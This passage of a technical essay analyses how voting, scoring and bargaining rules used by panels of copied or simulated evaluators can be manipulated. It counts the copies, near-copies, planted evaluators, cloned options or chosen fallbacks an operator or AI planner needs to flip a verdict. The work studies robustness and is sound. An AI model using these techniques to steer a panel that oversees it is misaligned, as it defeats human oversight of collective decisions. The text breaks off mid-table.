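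Any fixed roll gradually becomes outdated, because children born after the cut-off will live in the chosen world and have a stake in it. But admitting new minds on the same terms as children would let copies back in. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital populations could undergo centuries' worth of growth in a fraction of a human lifetime. In their later paper, they conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

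## How many copies it takes to flip a verdict

If a society neither restricts copying nor makes copies share a vote, each extra copy gets a full vote. How many copies an operator needs to flip the verdict depends on the aggregation rule and on how far behind the operator's preferred world starts. The panel of nine illustrates both factors. Four evaluators rank the worlds A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, B, A.

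### Copies under ranking rules

Under a rule based on head-to-head majorities, each copy of an evaluator who prefers A to B cuts B's margin over A by one. Reversing a margin of *m* therefore takes *m* + 1 copies, which is why two copies of an A supporter were enough to make A the pairwise winner. C already beats A but loses to B by 7 to 2, a margin of 5, so it takes six copies of a C supporter for C to beat B by 8 to 7.

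Under the Borda count, A needs five copies. B leads C 12 to 7. Each added copy of a C supporter gives C two points and B one, so C passes B at the sixth copy, 19 to 18.

C wins more easily under instant-runoff voting, because the copies only have to keep C out of last place in the first round. With two copies of a C supporter added, A and C have four first places each and B has three, so B drops out. All three of B's supporters rank C second, so C beats A by 7 to 4.

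| Rule | Original winner | Copies for A to win | Copies for C to win | Same proportions, 900 evaluators (A / C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | 0 | 3 | 0 / 201 |
| Instant runoff | B | 2 | 2 | 101 / 101 |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze, Kemeny | B | 2 | 6 | 101 / 501 |
| Borda count | B | 5 | 6 | 401 / 501 |

*Each column counts copies of one evaluator who ranks the named world first. Ties do not count as wins. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking of all the worlds that agrees with the evaluators on the most pairwise comparisons.*

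The number of copies needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the panel. With 900 evaluators, the operator needs 101 copies to make A the pairwise winner, which is about a tenth of the enlarged panel. If each copy uses as much compute as any other evaluator, the operator needs only 11% more compute, whether the panel has 900 members or nine million.

Copying can make even a world with a single supporter win. Under the majority-based rules, plurality and instant runoff, *n* − 1 copies of one member of a panel of *n* always suffice, because that member's ranking then has more than half the votes. The Borda count can require more. If everyone else ranks B first and A last, while A's one supporter ranks B second, it takes (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1) copies with *m* worlds on the ballot. For nine evaluators, that is 16 copies with three worlds and 72 with ten, compared with 8 under the other rules.

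But the Borda count is also vulnerable to copied worlds, and the two methods reinforce each other. One clone of A ties A and B at 17 points, and one copy of an A supporter then gives A a 20 to 18 win. A system that is both planner and operator could therefore use one clone and one copy instead of five copies.

The operator can also flip the verdict with fewer copies by changing them slightly. Suppose near-copies of an A supporter rank the worlds A, C, B instead of A, B, C. Each gives A two points and B none, so A wins the Borda count by 14 to 12 after three of them. This wouldn't reduce the number of copies needed under ranked pairs, where A still has to reverse the same majorities.

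### Means, trimmed means and medians

When evaluators give scores, the operator can also choose between stronger and weaker supporters. Suppose the nine evaluators score a single world on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 100, 70, 60, 40, 40, 30, 30, 20 and 20, and the operator adopts it if the combined score is 50 or more.

The mean score is 45.6, so the world fails. Adding one copy of the evaluator who gave it 100 raises the mean to 51, and the world passes.

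A trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme scores. If the operator drops the highest and the lowest, the other seven average 41.4. After one copy there are two scores of 100, and the operator drops only one, so the average rises to 48.75. A second copy raises it to 54.4.

The median starts at 40 and stays there when the operator adds one or two copies. A third copy brings the panel to twelve scores, and the median becomes exactly 50, the average of the middle two scores, 40 and 60. If the operator used the lower of those two scores instead of their average, it would take a fourth copy to flip the verdict.

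The order of resistance changes if the operator copies a more moderate supporter:

| Score given by the copied evaluator | Copies to pass on the mean | On the trimmed mean | On the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 70 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The mean depends on the size of each score. The nine scores fall 40 points short of the 450 needed, and each added copy raises the required total by 50, so a copy that gives 60 closes the gap by only 10. The median depends almost entirely on which side of the threshold each score is on, so a 60 and a 100 have nearly the same effect. It works almost like a vote on whether to adopt the world, starting with three evaluators in favour and six against. An operator free to copy anyone will choose the evaluator who gave 100, so the median takes the most copies to flip here, but only two more than the mean.

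Statisticians developed medians and trimmed means partly to cope with faulty data. They measure this robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can move a result arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to Frank Hampel's work in 1968 and 1971. On an unlimited scale, one bad score can ruin a mean, but ruining a median takes as many bad scores as good ones. No method can have a breakdown point above half if adding the same amount to every score moves its result by that amount. If half the scores cluster around one value and half around another far away, nothing in the scores shows which cluster is genuine.

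An operator can flip a panel's verdict with fewer copies than the median's breakdown point of one half suggests. The operator only needs to move the median past 50, not arbitrarily far, and three copies on a panel of twelve, a quarter of its members, are enough.

More importantly, the guarantee assumes that the share of bad data is limited. This is often reasonable for measuring instruments, which rarely all fail in the same way, but an operator who can copy evaluators controls that share. It takes more copies to move the median far than to move the mean, but once an evaluator and its copies are a majority, the median is that evaluator's score. Adding eight copies of the evaluator who gave 100 makes nine of the seventeen scores 100, so the median is 100, while the mean is only 71.

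Trimming more scores doesn't solve this. A rule that drops a fixed number of scores from the top can offset only that many extra copies. If the rule drops a quarter of the scores from each end, rounding down, the world still passes after two copies. With three copies, the rule drops three runs of the same evaluator from the top, but it also drops the scores of three different evaluators from the bottom (20, 20 and 30), who are the strongest genuine opponents. Requiring a supermajority would raise the number of copies needed, but the operator could make those too.

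### Why enough copies win under any scoring rule

The same thing happens under every scoring rule, meaning any rule in which each ballot gives points to each world and the highest total wins. Plurality, the Borda count and the mean are all of this kind. Let S(x) be the original panel's total for world x. The operator picks a sub-panel, which may be a single evaluator, whose own total for x is s(x) and whose only choice is A. After *n* copies of the whole sub-panel, world x has

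S(x) + *n* s(x)

points. A wins once, for every other world x,

*n* > (S(x) − S(A)) / (s(A) − s(x)).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *n*, and its denominator is positive because the sub-panel gives A more points than x. So some number of copies is always large enough. In the Borda example, the fraction for B is (12 − 8)/(2 − 1) = 4, so A wins at the fifth copy.

If the sub-panel is tied between A and B, copying it adds equally to both. With enough copies, A and B both rank above all other worlds, and the original panel decides between them.

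Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, makes this behaviour an axiom, which he calls overwhelming majority. Write F for the rule, α for one collection of ballots and β for another. The axiom requires that, for all sufficiently large *n*,

F(*n*α + β) ⊆ F(α).

If enough blocs vote like bloc α, a single bloc β can at most choose among α's tied winners. With copying, α can be one evaluator and β the entire original panel of nine, so the axiom implies that enough copies of one evaluator leave the original panel able, at most, to break that evaluator's ties.

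John Smith and Peyton Young earlier called this condition continuity, and Brandl and Brandt's theorem uses a version of it. Young's 1975 theorem characterizes scoring rules for ballots that rank the options. Myerson extends the result to any finite set of possible ballots, including those used in approval voting, where voters give one point to each option they approve of. He proves that an anonymous rule must be a scoring rule if it satisfies reinforcement, overwhelming majority and neutrality (equal treatment of all options).

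A designer who wants to keep reinforcement and neutrality could try giving up overwhelming majority. In Myerson's example of such a rule, each voter names a first and a second choice, the option with the most first places wins, and second places break ties. Suppose one evaluator lists A then C, and another lists B then A. A and B tie on first places, and A wins on second places. If an outsider who lists B then C joins the panel, B has one more first place than A and wins, however many times the operator runs the original pair.

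But this protection works only if the operator runs the two evaluators equally often. If the operator runs the evaluator that favours A one extra time, A and B tie on first places and A wins the tiebreak.

Giving up neutrality doesn't help much either. Another of Myerson's examples weights votes for three options at 1, √2 and √3. With those weights applied to A, B and C in that order, the panel of nine gives A 4 points, B about 4.2 and C about 3.5. B now wins instead of A, but adding one copy of an A supporter raises A to 5 points, and A wins again. The weights favour some worlds over others, but they don't limit how many votes a world can receive.

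This theorem does not cover ranked pairs or the Schulze method. Both always elect a pairwise winner if there is one, and Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, point out that no scoring rule does. But head-to-head margins add up as points do. If the copied sub-panel prefers A to every other world by majority, each copy adds to A's margin against all of them, and A eventually becomes the whole panel's pairwise winner.

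Young and Levenglick also show that Kemeny's rule can respect pairwise winners and satisfy a suitably interpreted form of consistency between groups. The rule produces a full ranking, so copying an evaluator can determine the order of the other options as well as the winner. On the original panel, the rule gives B, C, A. After two copies of an A supporter are added, it gives A, B, C, which is the copied evaluator's own ranking.

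### Drawing one evaluator at random

Random dictatorship, the lottery that adopts one randomly drawn evaluator's first choice, responds to copies more gradually. On the panel of nine, A's chance starts at 4/9. It rises to 5/10 with one copy of an A supporter and to 6/11 with two. In general, after *k* copies it is

(4 + *k*)/(9 + *k*).

No single copy reverses the verdict. Each further copy also adds less than the last, so it takes 41 copies to reach 90% and 491 to reach 99%. B and C keep some chance however many copies the operator makes, but that chance is negligible if the operator can make a trillion.

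This lottery is attractive because evaluators have no reason to lie about their rankings. If it draws someone else's ballot, their own makes no difference, and if it draws theirs, they want their real first choice at the top. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) considers rules for choosing among at least three options that never give a chance to an option everyone ranks below some other option. It proves that if nobody can ever gain by misrepresenting a ranking, the rule must draw one voter, with a fixed chance for each, and pick that voter's first choice.

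An operator can change those fixed chances by copying an evaluator. Gibbard's theorem assumes a given number of voters and concerns whether any of them would gain by submitting a false ranking. A second run of the same evaluator adds another true ranking, so the theorem gives no protection against it.

Gibbard describes another scheme in which voters cannot gain by lying. It draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. At first A has no chance, because it loses to both B and C. Adding two copies of an A supporter makes A beat both, so it wins whenever it is drawn, which happens two times in three. More copies don't raise A's chance further, because A can't win when the draw is between B and C.

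This limits copying, but it also limits the chances of a world that everybody ranks first. With *m* worlds on the ballot, such a world wins with a probability of only 2/*m*, or one in five when there are ten worlds. A planner can also weaken the limit on copying by adding clones of a world to the ballot. If it adds two slightly worse versions of A to the three original worlds, only one of the ten possible pairs contains no version of A. After the two copies, some version of A then wins nine times in ten. Gibbard presents both schemes as unattractive and calls all mixtures of this kind "grossly defective" as ways to make community decisions.

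### Maximizing the product of utilities

Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950, works with how much each evaluator would gain from an agreement. Each has a fallback, the utility it would get if there were no agreement, and the procedure chooses the outcome that makes the product of everyone's gains as large as possible. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, sets out the four axioms that lead to this rule:

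- No other available outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off.
- Changing the scale or zero point of anyone's utility makes no difference.
- The numbering of the players makes no difference.
- Removing outcomes that the players didn't choose makes no difference, as long as the chosen outcome and the fallback remain.

Without the third axiom, players can have unequal weights. The rule then maximizes

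(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × …

where uᵢ is player *i*'s utility, dᵢ its fallback and wᵢ its weight, which Vazirani calls its clout. A player with a weight of 3 appears in the product three times, just as it would if the operator ran two copies. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that, for two players, the unequally weighted solutions are precisely those that replicating the players produces.

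Nash's theory allows lotteries between outcomes. Suppose each of the nine evaluators gets a utility of 2 from its first choice, 1 from its second and 0 from its last, with a fallback of 0. The Nash solution on the original panel is B for certain. If a lottery gives A a probability of *p* and B the rest, each A supporter gets an expected utility of 1 + *p*, while the other five get amounts proportional to 1 − *p*. After *k* copies of an A supporter, the product is proportional to

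(1 + *p*)^(4 + *k*) × (1 − *p*)^5.

The first copy changes nothing, because the two exponents are then equal and any *p* above zero lowers the product. From the second copy on, the best value is *p* = (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 9), and C has zero probability in the lottery however many copies are added.

| Copies of an A supporter | A's chance, one ballot drawn | A's chance, two worlds drawn | A's chance, Nash lottery |
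|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 55% | 67% | 9% |
| 5 | 64% | 67% | 29% |
| 11 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 91 | 95% | 67% | 90% |

*When two worlds are drawn, a coin toss settles tied votes.*

B is hard to displace under Nash bargaining because it is a compromise that nobody ranks last. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) use a similar example in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, where the bargainers are the moral theories a person is unsure between. Each of two theories gives its favourite option a value of 1, the other's favourite 0 and a compromise 0.7. If both theories get 0 when bargaining fails, the Nash solution is the compromise as long as each theory has between 30% and 70% of the weight. Starting from equal weights, adding one copy of a theory raises its share to two thirds, and the compromise still wins. A second copy raises its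 share to three quarters, and the solution then gives its favourite option a one-in-six chance.

The protection disappears when there is no compromise option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with two theories and two options, if each theory's fallback is its worse option, the Nash solution gives the same odds as drawing a theory at random in proportion to its weight. So if the panel could choose only A or B, adding two copies would raise A's chance from 4/9 to 6/11, as it does when the operator draws a ballot.

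The result is different if the operator must choose one world outright. A gives five evaluators no gain, so its product is 0, while B's is 8. No number of copies can raise A's product above 0, so every evaluator has a veto over worlds no better than its fallback. One planted evaluator could also block B by giving it a zero.

This resistance depends on how high the fallback is. If it is one point lower for everyone, the gains from a first, second and last choice are 3, 2 and 1, so A's product is 81 and B's is 1,728. Each copy of an A supporter multiplies A's product by 3 and B's by 2, so A overtakes B at the eighth copy. An operator that can set the fallback can therefore remove the veto before copying any evaluators.

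Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that it isn't clear what the fallback should be for moral theories. One option they suggest is the result of drawing a theory at random. Copying an evaluator on a panel would then improve its fallback as well as raise its exponent. Two copies of an A supporter would raise its expected utility from the random draw from 1.22 to 1.36, giving it more to lose from any agreement on B.

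Copying an evaluator has no effect if the copies split the original's weight, because x^α × x^β = x^(α + β). Ten copies, each with a tenth of the original's exponent, together contribute as much to the product as the original did alone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this clone independence, where the clones are copied bargainers. Tideman uses "clones" for similar options on a ballot.

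## Rules that ignore copies and what they give up

A designer could choose a rule that ignores copies, so that the verdict stays the same however many times the operator runs evaluators already on the panel. Such rules exist, but they treat 99 people who agree the same as one person run 99 times.

With only two worlds, A and B, an anonymous rule that ignores copies can depend only on whether A has any supporters and whether B has any. If a panel has one supporter of each, adding 98 copies of either supporter can't change the verdict. The rule must therefore give the same verdict when the panel favors A by 99 to 1 as when it favors B by 99 to 1.

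A rule that ignores copies must give the same verdict for a 99 to 1 panel as for a 1 to 99 panel. If the rule is also neutral, swapping the names of A and B must swap its verdict. That swap turns one panel into the other, so the rule can't pick either world and can only declare a tie or toss a fair coin. A rule that isn't neutral can have a default, such as keeping A unless everyone prefers B.

If a rule that ignores copies follows the panel whenever everyone agrees, a single newcomer can change a unanimous verdict, however large the panel is. Suppose a million A supporters get A, and a million B supporters get B. Adding one dissenter to either panel produces a split panel, and the rule must give both split panels the same verdict because it ignores copies. That verdict can't be both A and B, so the dissenter changes the verdict of at least one panel. The argument also works with more than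 two worlds if everyone on one panel submits the same ranking with A on top and everyone on the other submits the same ranking with B on top.

### Why a copy changes nothing

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, study votes in which the organizer can't check who is voting, as in many online polls. They start from two conditions:

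- **False-name-proofness:** an evaluator never gets a result it prefers by submitting its ranking more than once. The strong form also covers extra ballots that differ from the first.
- **Participation:** an evaluator never gets a worse result, by its own lights, by voting than by staying away.

Together these conditions imply that adding a copy never changes the result. Take any panel and add a copy of one evaluator, Ann.

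1. By false-name-proofness, Ann doesn't prefer the new winner to the old one.
2. The copy is a voter too. By participation, it doesn't prefer the old winner, which it would have got by staying away, to the new one.
3. Ann and the copy have the same ranking, so neither winner is above the other in Ann's ranking.
4. The ranking has no ties, so the two winners are the same world.

False-name-proofness alone wouldn't stop an operator from changing the verdict by copying evaluators. Suppose a panel's rule gives the chosen world some feature if exactly one evaluator wants it. That evaluator has no reason to copy itself, because a second vote would remove the feature, but an operator who dislikes the feature could copy the evaluator to get it removed. Participation excludes this rule, since the copy would do better by staying away.

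The conclusion of the proof doesn't depend on who makes the copy or why, so theorems about voters' incentives also apply to copying by the operator, even though the operator isn't a voter and may want something that no evaluator wants. If copying Ann never changes the winner, an operator can't gain by copying her, whatever it prefers.

The two conditions also imply anonymity. The organizer can move Ann's ballot to another name by adding a copy under the new name and then removing the original, and neither step changes the result. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a platform that wants to follow a particular public figure's views. If that person has no account, an impostor can open one in their name and take over their influence.

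No rule that always names a single winner can satisfy both conditions and neutrality. If three evaluators rank the worlds A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then renaming A as B, B as C, and C as A leaves the panel with the same three rankings. An anonymous rule must therefore choose the same winner, but a neutral rule must choose a different one, because the renaming changes every world's name.

This impossibility is less damaging than it sounds, because ordinary majority voting also needs a tiebreak when a panel divides evenly. But exact ties are rare when 900 people vote between two worlds, whereas a neutral rule that ignores copies produces a tie whenever panel members disagree.

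With more than two worlds, a rule can ignore copies and still use quite a lot of information. Bonifacio and Fioravanti note that any rule that depends only on which rankings appear, not how often, is false-name-proof in the weaker sense. For example, the operator could keep one ballot per distinct ranking and use the Borda count with a fixed tie-breaking order. This rule also satisfies participation, because an added ballot changes nothing if its ranking is already present, and otherwise gives more points to the worlds it places higher.

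The panel of nine contains three distinct rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, B, A. If each ranking counts once, B gets 4 points, C gets 3 and A gets 2. Adding copies of these rankings doesn't change the scores. But B would also win if 898 of 900 evaluators ranked the worlds A, B, C and one evaluator submitted each of the other two rankings.

Near-copies defeat this rule easily. If the operator adds a version of an A supporter that ranks the worlds A, C, B, all three worlds have 4 points. With ten worlds on the ballot, the operator could choose from 362,880 different rankings that put A first.

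### Lotteries that also resist near-copies

The strong form of false-name-proofness covers near-copies, but far fewer rules satisfy it. Fioravanti and Massó (2024) show in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences* that if an anonymous rule satisfies both this form and participation, nobody has a reason to lie. Suppose Ann considers submitting a false ranking instead of her true one. The strong form means that adding the false ballot to her true one can't help her. Participation means that then removing the true ballot can't help her either. Only the false ballot is left after these two steps, so lying never gets her a better result than telling the truth.

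By a theorem that Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s, a rule that doesn't use chance and lets at least three worlds win can remove every reason to lie only if one voter dictates the result. A dictatorship isn't anonymous, so at most two worlds can ever win under a rule without chance that satisfies strong false-name-proofness and participation.

Lotteries allow slightly more. Conitzer (2008), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, proves that the neutral rules satisfying participation and the strong form are exactly those that work as follows:

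1. With some fixed probability *k*, pick one of the worlds at random, each with the same chance.
2. Otherwise, draw two worlds at random. If every evaluator prefers the same one, pick it. If they disagree, toss a fair coin.

This resembles the scheme of Gibbard's that draws two options and holds a majority vote, except that only a unanimous panel can affect the result. With *m* worlds on the ballot, let U(x) be the number of worlds that everyone ranks below x, and D(x) the number that everyone ranks above it. The chance of x is then

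1/*m* + (1 − *k*)(U(x) − D(x)) / (*m*(*m* − 1)).

On the panel of nine, the evaluators disagree about every pair, so each world gets a chance of 1/3 for any *k*. The 7-to-2 majority for B over C has no effect. Without the two C supporters, everyone would prefer B to C, and with *k* = 0 the chances would be 1/2 for B, 1/3 for A and 1/6 for C. Adding just one evaluator who ranks C above B would return all three chances to 1/3.

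Somebody on a large panel will usually disagree about any given pair, so the lottery chooses almost uniformly at random. Even a world that everyone ranks first is chosen with probability at most 2/*m*, the same limit as in Gibbard's scheme. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that such results assume extra votes cost nothing.

### Voting on features one at a time

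Rules can do more when preferences have a known structure. Suppose each world is a package of optional features, and every evaluator's preferences are separable, meaning that whether it likes adding a feature doesn't depend on what else is in the package. The panel can then vote on each feature separately and include those whose yes votes reach their quota. As long as nobody can vote twice, no evaluator has a reason to lie, whatever fixed quota each feature has.

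Fioravanti and Massó ask which rules remain if evaluators may also repeat their votes. They require that no evaluator can gain by repeating a vote (false-name-proofness) or by lying, and that any package of features can be chosen. Under these requirements, each feature must be accepted either whenever at least one evaluator votes yes or only when all of them do, however many vote.

On the panel of nine, a quota of five fails because somebody can gain by voting twice, whatever quota the designer sets for ten voters. If the feature has four supporters, it falls one vote short. A supporter who votes twice gives it five votes out of ten, so the quota for ten voters must be at least six to stop it from passing. But if the feature has five supporters, an opponent can then block it by voting twice, because it still has five votes and now needs at least six.

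The same problem rules out every quota except a single vote and unanimity. If one vote is enough, a feature fails only when it has no supporters, so nobody could gain by repeating a yes vote. If the vote must be unanimous, a single opponent already blocks the feature and doesn't need a second vote.

Different features can have different quotas, so a designer might let any evaluator demand a safeguard or veto an irreversible step. But then every evaluator, including a planted one, can single-handedly impose some features and block others. Fioravanti and Massó say the surviving rules are not appealing, especially for large groups, where unanimity is very unlikely.

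Bonifacio and Fioravanti allow rules under which evaluators may gain by lying, which permits a rule closer to majority voting. This rule lists each distinct favourite package once and includes a feature if more than half of the listed packages contain it. With separable preferences, it satisfies participation and the weaker form of false-name-proofness.

Ignoring exact copies doesn't stop near-copies from changing the result. Suppose the listed favourites are an empty package, one with only museums, and one with only parks. Neither feature is in more than half of the packages, so the result is the empty package. The parks supporter then adds two altered versions of itself, one that also wants museums and one that also wants theatres. Parks are now in three of the five listed packages, museums in two and theatres in one, so the result is the package with only parks.

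The rule can also fail participation when features interact. Bonifacio and Fioravanti imagine a member of a hiring committee who would welcome either Borda or Condorcet as a professor but expects chaos if the department hires both. Suppose one colleague's favourite package is Condorcet alone, and another's is both candidates. Condorcet is then in both listed packages and Borda in just one, so the department hires Condorcet alone. If the worried member votes to hire only Borda, each candidate is in two of the three packages and the department hires both, which is worse for the member than the result of not voting.

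They prove that if evaluators may have any preferences over packages, no rule can satisfy both participation and false-name-proofness while using only each evaluator's favourite package, treating all features alike and leaving every package a possible outcome.

### Worlds on a line

A panel can keep more of its influence if the worlds lie on a line and each evaluator prefers worlds closer to its own ideal. For example, the worlds might differ only in the percentage of resources set aside for later generations. Choosing the median ideal gives nobody a reason to lie, but it doesn't prevent copying. *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) gives the example of three people whose ideals are 1, 2 and 3. The median is 2, but if the person at 1 votes three times, it becomes 1.

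Some anonymous rules satisfy the strong form of false-name-proofness and never choose a point when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Every such rule has a target that the designer fixes in advance. The rule chooses the target if it lies between the lowest and highest ideals, and otherwise chooses the ideal nearest to it. This is the same as taking the median of the *n* ideals together with *n* − 1 votes for the target. Each extra evaluator adds one more vote for the target, which cancels the advantage of copying.

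Suppose nine evaluators have ideals of 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40, 60, 70 and 100 percent. If the target is 50, the result is 50, and no copied or planted evaluator can move it, because 50 will still lie between 20 and 100. If the target is 10, the result is 20. Copies still have no effect, but a planted evaluator with an ideal of 0 moves the result down to 10, and no lower.

A planted evaluator therefore has less power here than under a unanimity rule, but whoever sets the target has a lot of power. In this example, any target from 20 to 100 becomes the result, so an operator who can choose the target after seeing the evaluators' ideals can get any result in that range without copying an evaluator.

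The rule can also produce a result that is far from the evaluators' ideals on average. If one evaluator wants 0 percent, 99 want 10 percent and the target is 0, the result is 0. The total distance from the evaluators' ideals is then 990 points, compared with 10 if the result were 10 percent, which is the smallest possible total. Todo and colleagues prove that for every false-name-proof rule, whether or not it uses randomness, the worst-case ratio of the rule's total to the smallest possible total grows in proportion to the size of the panel.

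When two evaluators disagree, a rule that doesn't use chance must choose a result that misses at least one evaluator's ideal. If that evaluator is copied, a rule that ignores copies keeps the same result, so the total distance between the result and the evaluators' ideals grows with every copy. Moving the result to the copied evaluator's ideal would leave only the other evaluator dissatisfied.

These rules disadvantage the majority rather than the evaluator furthest from the result. The right target rule guarantees that the furthest evaluator's distance is at most twice the smallest possible. No rule that avoids chance can guarantee a smaller multiple, even if it only has to remove reasons to lie.

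### Duplicate states of the world

The theory of decisions under ignorance has a similar problem. The theory deals with choices made by someone who can list the possible states of the world but can't assign them probabilities. One old answer, the Laplace rule, treats all listed states as equally likely and picks the option with the best average outcome. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows how much the rule's choice depends on the list. Suppose option A is worth 8 in one state and 2 in another, while B is worth 1 and 7. The rule picks A, which averages 5 to B's 4. If the decision-maker splits the second state into two states with the same outcomes, the rule picks B, which now averages 5 to A's 4.

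If we replace the states with evaluators and the outcomes with scores, this becomes copying under the mean. The parallel holds only if a score of 7 means the same thing from every evaluator, just as a payoff of 7 is worth the same in every state.

John Milnor compared several rules for making decisions under complete ignorance in *Games Against Nature* (1951). One of his conditions, in the version published in 1954, is that duplicating a state shouldn't change how the options compare. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979), Maskin considers this the condition that best captures complete ignorance. He also treats states as individuals to carry results between decision theory and social choice.

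One of the theorems he restates, by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz, shows how much the condition restricts a rule. If a rule ignores duplicate states and how states are labelled, compares options consistently from one list to another, and never passes over an option for one that is no better in any state, it can use only the best and worst outcomes of each option. For a panel, this means only a world's highest and lowest scores can count.

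An argument from Gustafsson shows why the scores in between drop out. Here are three worlds and three evaluators:

| World | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Z | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If only Ann and Ben judge X and Y, the worlds tie, because swapping their scores turns one world into the other. Cara is a copy of Ben when the choice is between X and Y, so adding her must preserve the tie. Y and Z also tie, because swapping Ann's and Cara's scores turns one into the other. X and Z must therefore tie, even though Ben strongly prefers Z and the other two are indifferent. A world that Ann, Ben and Cara score 10, 5 and 0 is no worse than X and no better than Z for anyone, so it ties with both, and Ben's score of 5 doesn't affect the ranking.

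Gustafsson uses this argument to prove that no rule can ignore duplicates, treat states symmetrically, compare options consistently and always prefer an option that is better than another in some state and worse in none. He concludes that sensitivity to how someone divides up the states is a problem for every plausible rule, not just the Laplace rule.

A designer could avoid this problem by treating Ben and Cara as copies only if they agree about every world on the ballot. They agree about X and Y but not Z, so Cara would count separately once Z was on the ballot. The planner could then turn copies into separate evaluators by proposing a world they disagree about.

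The case for ignoring duplicates is also weaker for panels than for states. The number of states is arbitrary because anyone can split "rain" into rain on an even date and rain on an odd date. The number of evaluators is also arbitrary if the operator can run as many as they like. But if each evaluator represents a different person on an agreed roll, the number is not arbitrary, and a rule that ignores duplicates discards 98 legitimate votes when 99 people agree.

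### Maximin and the planted evaluator

The best-known rule that ignores duplicate states is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Maskin proves that it is the only such rule that meets some further conditions, including that only how outcomes rank matters and that the rule does not always pick the option with the highest possible payoff.

For rankings, maximin picks the world whose worst rank is highest. On the panel of nine, five evaluators put A last and four put C last, but nobody ranks B below second, so B wins. Copying evaluators can't change this result, because it only repeats ranks already there.

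Now suppose the operator plants one evaluator who ranks the worlds A, C, B. Each world is then last in somebody's ranking, so all three tie. If the operator breaks the tie at random, A's chance rises from zero to one third, and if the operator can choose the tiebreak, A wins. One planted evaluator has the same effect on a panel of 900 or nine million.

| Rule, on a panel of 900 in the same proportions | Copies of an A supporter for A to win | One planted evaluator (A, C, B) |
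|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | 101 | B still wins |
| Borda count | 401 | B still wins |
| Borda count, one ballot per distinct ranking | No number is enough | Three-way tie |
| Maximin | No number is enough | Three-way tie |
| Conitzer's lottery | No effect | No effect, each world stays at 1/3 |

A planted evaluator can even overturn a unanimous panel's choice. If 900 evaluators all rank the worlds B, A, C, then B wins under maximin because everyone ranks it first. Adding one evaluator who ranks them A, C, B makes A win, although the other 900 all prefer B, because A's lowest rank is second while B's and C's are third.

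Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. It would reflect Ben's preference for Z over X, but as Gustafsson notes, it doesn't ignore duplicates. When only Ann and Ben judge X and Y, each world has scores of 0 and 10, so the worlds tie. With a copy of Ben added, X has two zeros and Y has one, so Y wins.

An operator may not need to design a planted evaluator if a language model's ranking varies between runs, because a rule that ignores only exact copies treats each new ranking as a new evaluator's. Suppose the simulation of an A supporter returns A, C, B in 5% of runs. This ranking has about a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 45 independent runs. Keeping only each person's most frequent ranking before applying maximin would prevent this, but the operator would need to know which runs belong to which person.

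### What the strong form does against an operator

Strong false-name-proofness offers some protection against planted evaluators, depending on what the operator wants. If an evaluator already on the panel ranks the worlds exactly as the operator does, no extra ballots can produce a result the operator prefers. If any could, that evaluator would gain by submitting them itself, which the strong form forbids.

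This protection disappears when nobody on the panel shares the operator's preferences. Suppose a feature needs a unanimous vote and all nine evaluators want it. An operator who opposes the feature can block it by adding one evaluator who votes no. The rule still satisfies the strong form, because none of the nine would have wanted to cast that vote.

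## Giving less weight to evaluators who resemble one another

Between counting every copy and ignoring numbers altogether, a designer can let evaluators who resemble one another share their votes. The designer first needs a measure s(i, j) of how similar evaluators *i* and *j* are, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical. Each evaluator then gets the weight

w(i) = 1 / Σⱼ s(i, j),

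where the sum covers everyone on the panel, including the evaluator itself.

An evaluator who resembles nobody else has a sum of 1 and keeps a full vote. If the operator runs Ann ten times and no other evaluator resembles her, each run has a sum of 10 and a weight of 1/10, so the ten runs share one vote. Near-copies get slightly more. Ten versions of Ann with a similarity of 0.9 to one another each have a sum of 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, which gives them 1.1 votes between them. In general, a group of *k* evaluators with similarity *s* to one another and none to anyone else has

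k / (1 + (k − 1)s)

votes. This total never exceeds 1/s, so even a trillion near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 can't get more than 1.11 votes.

### Two faults in the simple weight

The formula works less well when similarity is a matter of degree across the whole panel. In the panel of nine, four evaluators rank the worlds A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, B, A. If the similarity of two evaluators is the share of the three head-to-head comparisons on which they agree, an A supporter has a similarity of 1/3 to each B supporter, because they agree only that B is better than C, and 0 to each C supporter. Each B supporter has a similarity of 2/3 to each C supporter.

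| Copies of an A supporter | Total weight of A, B, C | Of B, C, A | Of C, B, A | A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
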